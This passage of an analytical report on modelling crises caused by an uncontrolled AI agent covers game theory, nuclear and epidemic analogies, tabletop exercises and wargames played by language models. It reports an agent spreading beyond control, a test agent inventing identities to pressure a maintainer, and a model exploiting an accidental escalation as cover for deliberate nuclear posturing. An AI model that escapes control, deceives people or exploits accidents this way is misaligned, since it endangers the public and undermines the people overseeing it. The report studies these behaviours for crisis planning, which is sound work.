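In the running case, the agent is a third party that turns A and B against each other without trying to. To do so deliberately, an agent would have to understand their rivalry, expect to benefit from a conflict and plant evidence that investigators believed. No known incident combines all three, though the test agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer shows that an agent can deceive people. A designer could include deliberate provocation as an unlikely variant, to test whether B's case against A depends on clues that an intruder in B's own networks could have forged. However, if A were guilty, it could dismiss every piece of evidence by claiming that the agent had planted it.

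A designer should usually begin with the hazard model and give the agent aims only if they might change a government's decision. For example, B should isolate infected networks whether or not the agent is clever. But if B plans to announce which servers it will disconnect, it needs to consider whether the agent could read the announcement.

### A shared interest in containment

Nuclear strategists recognized that the superpowers had some interests in common. In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar both want to avoid a shooting. Each is the only danger to the other, so both are safe if neither shoots. In an AI crisis, the agent can seriously harm A and B even if neither attacks the other, so they may also need to work together.

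The next game shows how a shared threat can change a rivalry. Each government chooses either to help the other, by sharing logs and disconnecting servers, or to hold back. The table shows one government's gain compared with neither helping. The other government faces the same choices, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| | Other side helps | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | *J* | −30 |
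| **Hold back** | 20 | 0 |

A government that helps alone loses 30 because it reveals secrets and the agent survives. A government that holds back while the other helps gains 20, mostly from learning the other's secrets. Each government gains *J* if they contain the agent together.

While the agent is only a nuisance, *J* might be 10. Each government then does better to hold back whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent spreads and *J* rises to 50. Each government now does better to help, but only if the other helps too, so they face a coordination problem like the earlier assurance game.

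Let *q* be the chance that the other side will help. Helping is better when

*qJ* − 30(1 − *q*) > 20*q*, or *q* > 30 / (*J* + 10).

At *J* = 50, a government should help if it thinks the chance of receiving help is above 50 percent. At *J* = 90, a 30 percent chance is enough. Cooperation therefore requires less trust when the danger is greater, but it still requires some.

Suspicion can still prevent cooperation because B does not know whether A is a fellow victim. Suppose an innocent A would help with probability 0.8 and a guilty A never would. In the earlier example about ignored secrets, B ended up assigning a probability of 0.83 to A not having ordered the attack. The chance of receiving help is then 0.8 × 0.83, or about 0.66, so B should help at *J* = 50. If A could have faked the evidence, B's probability that A is innocent falls to 0.55 and the chance of help to 0.44, so B should hold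 back even though the agent is just as dangerous.

Participants in RAND's exercises faced a similar choice. If China had launched the cyberattack, they wanted to act assertively to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States needed to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. If the United States mobilized forces as a precaution, it could therefore lose the Chinese cooperation it might need.

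The two governments could also agree to stop the agent but disagree about how. RAND's participants thought it would be valuable to capture and study copies of the AI, but A would not want B to keep a copy of A's most valuable model. The governments might argue over whose networks should shut down first.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that rivalry and the need for coordination will remain in constant tension, which policymakers should manage rather than try to resolve. It advises Washington to create diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who read both recommendations would have reason to be careful about what to share.

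A shared danger does not necessarily lead to restraint before an accident. A RAND model of the AGI race includes both the advantage of moving first and risks such as uncontrolled AI, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favor faster development. Cooperation may be easier once an AI agent is causing visible damage, because each government can then compare a present loss with the secrets it would give up by cooperating.

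Modelers should add a loss that both sides suffer for as long as the agent survives, and a joint containment move that reveals as little as possible. Hatz describes a historical study of US nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technology required close technical work and a lot of trust. So in the first hours, A and B would do better to exchange server addresses than to examine the model together.

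### Should modelers keep the nuclear comparison?

The best argument for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that nuclear strategy supplies ideas that would take years to develop from scratch. Rehman finds no other body of strategic thought that matches nuclear deterrence theory on mutual vulnerability and escalation. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the term "crisis stability" helps explain why a rival might be tempted to strike an easily disabled data center, even though data centers differ greatly from missile silos.

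Officials also know the nuclear institutions. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that nuclear policy experts are well placed to help govern AI risks. In an emergency, staff who have exchanged missile notifications for years could handle a notification about an AI system more easily than a new office.

Critics reply that the familiarity of the nuclear comparison may encourage the wrong policies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the comparison exaggerates governments' ability to control its spread and overemphasizes weapons. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes a similar point, noting that tens of firms and countries develop AI.

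These objections are strong against plans to restrict access to AI as governments restrict access to plutonium. They are weaker against the tools in a crisis model, since the first-strike game does not depend on AI being scarce. The emphasis on weapons is a more serious problem for a crisis model, because officials who think of an AI system as a kind of warhead may assume that someone launched it, which is the mistake B most needs to avoid.

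Hatz's review also gives only limited support for applying nuclear strategy to AI. It includes only works that use nuclear history to derive lessons for AI, and most of the researchers who wrote them had presumably already decided that the comparison was worthwhile. The concepts are also less thoroughly tested than their long use suggests, since Hatz notes that researchers who use the nuclear precedent acknowledge having only one case to learn from. Nuclear theory is therefore a good source of questions and possible moves, but its record does not show how an AI crisis would end.

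### Cyber conflict and epidemics

Cyber conflict is a better guide to how B will interpret the evidence. Companies own many of the targets, spying can look like preparation for an attack, and governments tolerate many intrusions they could treat as hostile. The Bulletin essay recommends studying efforts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, especially norms for responsible behavior. A useful norm for the running case would be that governments disconnect attacking servers when a victim asks, which would make the disputed duty of due diligence more specific.

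People can usually call off a cyber operation if a crisis becomes too dangerous. States may have avoided war over past cyberattacks partly because the operators held back. An uncontrolled AI agent might not hold back, so relying on those cases could make an AI crisis look safer than it is.

Epidemics are a better guide to the agent's spread. An infected person can pass on a disease before showing symptoms, much as the agent spread through B's networks before the ports stopped. Doctors can also isolate patients before anyone knows where an outbreak began. The comparison also helps explain why a government might stay silent, since a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and travel. Jackson argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become easier to transmit. For B, resilience means having backups and separated networks that limit the damage if the agent gets in.

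The epidemic comparison has limits too. Unlike a virus, an AI agent could read the defenders' plans. Defenders against an agent have some advantages over doctors, because they can restore a computer from a backup and send a software fix around the world within hours. Sharing samples is harder, however, because a copy of the agent may contain a company's trade secrets. Treating the agent as a disease also would not stop governments from suspecting each other, as Washington and Beijing did over the origin of COVID-19.

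A crisis model can use each of the three comparisons for a different part of the problem. The epidemic part calculates how many servers the agent holds each day, the cyber part determines what evidence each government sees, and the nuclear part models whether either government will strike. The governments' decisions then affect how the agent spreads.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent doubles its servers each day, and that the governments then catch 60 percent of them if they share their logs but only 40 percent if they work separately. Starting from 100 servers, the agent would have about 21 after a week if the governments cooperated and 358 if they worked separately. The larger outbreak would give both governments more reason to help each other. It would also make waiting more dangerous for B, so B would be more tempted to disable A's servers without asking.

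## Testing the model in exercises and simulations

In the model so far, the two governments have chosen their moves by fixed rules. Real officials may reason differently, disagree among themselves or think of a move that isn't on the ladder. A designer can look for such surprises by having people play the two governments.

### Setting up the exercise

In a tabletop exercise, players take on official roles and talk through their response to a crisis as it unfolds. The running case needs players for both governments, because escalation depends on how each side interprets the other's moves. A control team runs the game, plays all other actors and decides the outcome of each move. The team sizes below are illustrative.

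| Team | Players | What it knows at hour 0 | What it can learn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of A | 5 | Ports have stopped in B; its agencies deny an attack | That weights are missing, if the laboratory reports it |
| Laboratory in A | 2 | Nothing unusual | The transfer by hour 24; its cause by day 7 |
| Government of B | 5 | Ports and payments are failing | Where the attacking servers are by hour 24; which model is attacking by day 7 |
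| Control team | 3 | Everything, including the true cause | What the players decide |

The teams sit in separate rooms and communicate only through the control team, which can delay messages if the scenario requires it. For example, the game could have four turns, at hour 0, hour 24, day 4 and day 7, with half an hour of discussion for each. In every turn, both governments write down their moves before either learns the other's. The control team needs written rules for the agent's spread, such as the daily doubling in the earlier examples, so that a referee cannot speed it up to make the discussion more interesting.

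B's players must not know the true cause of the attack. If the cause is an uncontrolled agent in every game, later players will hear about it from earlier ones. In some games, the control team should therefore tell A's players, on a card, that they ordered the attack, and B's players should know that this can happen.

A useful record includes what the players believed as well as what they did. Before each move, a team writes down the move, its purpose and the probability it gives each explanation. Two referees then independently place the move on the 14-rung ladder. The other government's players rate it too, without seeing its stated purpose. If they rate it much higher than the team that made it did, that is a sign of inadvertent escalation.

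The simplest overall score is the highest rung either government reached. Because the rung numbers only show order, counting the games in which a government reached rung 9 makes more sense than averaging the rungs. The referees should also note private messages and offers of help, which are not on the ladder. Otherwise, a game that calms down after rung 9 looks the same as one still getting worse when time runs out.

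### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency is the existing exercise closest to the running case. Smith and colleagues ran it four times at RAND over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and each run lasted two hours. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

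In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories.

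The main finding, as mentioned earlier, was that the players saw their responses to different attackers as mutually exclusive.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Necessary partner |

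Whatever the cause of the crisis, players wanted to strengthen the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centers that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps resemble the early measures available to B.

The players favored more aggressive responses because they feared further attacks. In the second turn, they looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing that existed before the crisis.

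The four runs had 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. Everyone in the fourth run was an official, while the third run had 12 players, mostly junior analysts, with one official among them. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the response options between runs. Agreement among such different groups is encouraging, but the runs were not repetitions of one experiment.

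Nobody played China, so the participants could recommend cooperation without finding out whether Beijing would agree. They also received the correct attribution as a fact. In a real crisis, it would come from investigators whose evidence officials might doubt, or from a foreign government they distrusted. RAND had also written the second turn in advance, so the agents spread no matter how well the players responded in the first. The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters to American policymakers, but it could not show two governments provoking each other. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly, which would begin to show how much difference quick attribution makes.

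### What other exercises found

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios in a RAND series that also includes Cyber Surprise. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs across the nine, with more than 1,400 player hours, and described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports a total of hundreds of simulations.

Two other scenarios in the series are useful for comparison. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a race to AGI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND Europe and its partners used the same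 two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which states and technology companies compete to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews four years of running the game.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Who has players | Situation |
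|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | US government | Unexplained cyberattack, then uncontrolled agents |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per run | US government | China starts a $200 billion AGI program; a US company then says it has reached AGI |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | US government | AI-generated virus; states and other groups seek similar weapons |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 per run | One national cabinet | Criminals misuse a government-backed model; a rival then releases an equally capable open-weight model |
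| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12 per game | Two states and two companies | Race to radically transformative AI |

In Two Moonshots, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses and more seriously considered options that could undermine crisis stability. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This fits the first-strike game, in which fear of permanent defeat makes a strike more attractive. But the participants held these beliefs before the exercise, and those who already favored a hard line may have found the idea of a lasting advantage more convincing. A designer could test whether the belief itself leads to more aggressive responses by giving randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports about how long the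 advantage would last.

Intelligence Rising has players on both sides, so its facilitators could watch a race turn into a conflict. In quite a few games, the group behind in the race attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and a few ended with players using nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up military power could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because players had to arm in public but could develop cyber capabilities secretly.

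**Cooperation.** The best outcomes in games of Intelligence Rising usually required states to recognize the danger early and build trust over several turns. The few agreements to slow development or share it often broke down because somebody cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

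The European exercises covered cooperation inside a country and with its allies. The cabinet had publicly backed and funded the developer of the misused model, so ministers could not act against the company without admitting their own failure. A's government might be just as reluctant to expose its leading laboratory. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Because the attackers were criminals, the exercises provide little evidence about a confrontation between states.

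Some findings follow partly from how an exercise is designed. The game Intelligence Rising was set up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and its designers then observed that governments usually reacted too late. The three lead facilitators had helped design the game, ruled on players' moves and then drew the lessons. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. They also report that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but most games took place in Britain or the United States, so this mainly shows how Western players imagine China.

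The players' requests also reflect what each scenario lacked. They asked above all for attribution in Robot Insurgency and for better disease surveillance in Viral Uplift. In Europe, where the government depended on the developer's account of its model, officials wanted independent technical experts. These requests are all sensible, but separate exercises cannot show which a government should fund first.

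### Language models as players

People who can play a foreign government well are hard to find, so some exercise designers now use AI instead. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise led by the Washington think tank CSIS, members of the US House of Representatives played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Unlike a script, an AI opponent can react to the players' moves. But no documented operation involves an AI system that China has lost control of, so the agent's moves in the running case would be guesses about what Beijing would do.

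Researchers have also let language models play every side. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used five models that are now obsolete. In each game, copies of the same model played eight invented nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 turns. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers scored each action by severity.

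| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Nonviolent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. In the scenario without an initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

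An average score is also a poor measure of danger, because fifteen acts of posturing add up to the same total as one nuclear strike. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat only 4.4, although GPT-4 committed no violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions. Ranking the two models by the highest rung each reached would have reversed their order.

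Payne's nuclear crisis study, published in February 2026, used newer models and a more realistic game. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, and the games totaled 329 turns. The two sides moved at the same time. They announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne's scale assigns 125 to nuclear signaling, 450 to using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 to threatening a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 to full nuclear war. Concessions have negative values.

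| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

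Payne's study is especially relevant here because it also included accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times after an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that its unintended escalation could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A designer could add this rule to the running case to see whether human players in A's position would be equally tempted.

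### Why this is not evidence of how governments would behave

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on Payne's list, even when it was losing. Real leaders do make concessions, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A model that never makes them cannot reproduce how that crisis ended. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may tend to escalate because scholars write more about how conflicts grow than about how they subside, but they did not test this.

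Models may also give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 situations involving nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

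The language used in a simulation can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the English games and none of the Japanese ones. In the English games, the figure rose to 93 percent when the model was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models recommended a strike nearly every time in any language.

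An instruction to think in English more than doubled the likelihood of a strike in simulation, but it would not have that effect on a real cabinet. These simulations show how particular models play under particular instructions. This is useful if officials might ask such models for advice, but B cannot use it to predict what A's leaders will do. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models' responses to a US-China crisis could be more aggressive than those of human experts.

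Human players are only a partial substitute for a government, since they don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. But former officials know how ministries argue, what lawyers object to and how long an order takes to reach the people who carry it out. Language models are more useful for testing the rules before people play. A few hundred automated games may show, for example, that B can always win by disabling every server at once, which would mean that the designer had made this move too easy.

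### A controlled test for the running case

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one type of policy game that gathers experts' views of a problem and another that varies the conditions to see how decisions change. Robot Insurgency is mainly the first type. Testing the crisis model requires the second type, with versions that each differ from a basic game in only one respect.

| Version | Strong evidence about the cause | Laboratory finds the loss | Contact between A and B |
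|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Day 7 | Hour 24 | Through ambassadors, with a 12-hour delay |
| Faster attribution | Hour 24 | Hour 24 | Through ambassadors, with a 12-hour delay |
| Later discovery | Day 7 | Day 4 | Through ambassadors, with a 12-hour delay |
| Hotline | Day 7 | Hour 24 | Staffed line, with a 30-minute delay |

The designer randomly assigns groups to versions and uses new players each time, because anyone who has played before knows too much about the game. A should be guilty in the same share of games in every version, and the designer should analyze those games separately. The main comparison is between the highest rung reached in each version and the highest rung reached in the basic game.

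The designer should write down the model's predictions before the first game. For example, faster attribution should lower the highest rung reached when A is innocent, and a hotline should help only if B's players read A's message in time and believe it. The players' written probabilities help explain the result. Suppose B's players often disable servers in A although they put the chance of a deliberate attack at only 10 percent. The damage they expect from waiting is then probably a stronger motive than fear of A, and faster help with the agent may do more to stop them than reassurance.

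A handful of games is not enough for such a comparison. Suppose a hotline makes no difference and every game has a 50 percent chance of reaching rung 9. If a designer plays four games with a hotline and four without, there is a 14 percent chance that the hotline will look like a success by luck alone, with at least two more games reaching rung 9 without it than with it.

Suppose a hotline really cuts the share of games that reach rung 9 from 60 to 30 percent. To detect this effect by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection), the designer would need about 42 games with the hotline and 42 without. With 12 players per game across the three playing teams, one comparison would take about 1,000 people, or 20 times as many as took part in Robot Insurgency.

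It is cheaper to start with a single decision. The designer gives several hundred people the evidence B has at hour 30, with or without a hotline message from A, and asks each to choose a move. This produces many independent answers, but it leaves out group discussion and A's response. The designer can then run full games on the versions that changed people's choices the most.

A single game can show that a path to escalation is plausible, for example if experienced players on A's side mistake B's containment for an attack. Players may also invent a useful move, which the designer can add to the escalation ladder. Repeated games can show whether a hotline or faster attribution tends to help, but neither the games nor the model can give the probability of war.

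### Signs of a badly built exercise

- **The title or briefing gives away the cause.** People invited to a "Day After AGI" exercise may suspect an AI before they have seen any evidence.
- **Only one government has players.** A scripted rival cannot misunderstand a move or take offense at it.
- **The next turn is the same whatever the players do.** They then have no reason to weigh the consequences of a reckless choice.
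- **The list of moves leaves out questions, delays and concessions.** Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions to check for missing answers, and a designer can do the same.
- **The referee knows which result the sponsor wants.** This is especially risky if the referee also decides whether a disputed move succeeds.
- **Two versions differ in several ways, but the report credits only one of them.** A hotline that also brings better evidence tests two things at once.
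- **The report gives only the group's final recommendation.** Readers cannot tell whether everyone agreed or one former minister talked the others round.
- **Every outcome would have supported the model.** If peace proves that the hotline works and war proves that it needs more money, the designer has not tested anything.
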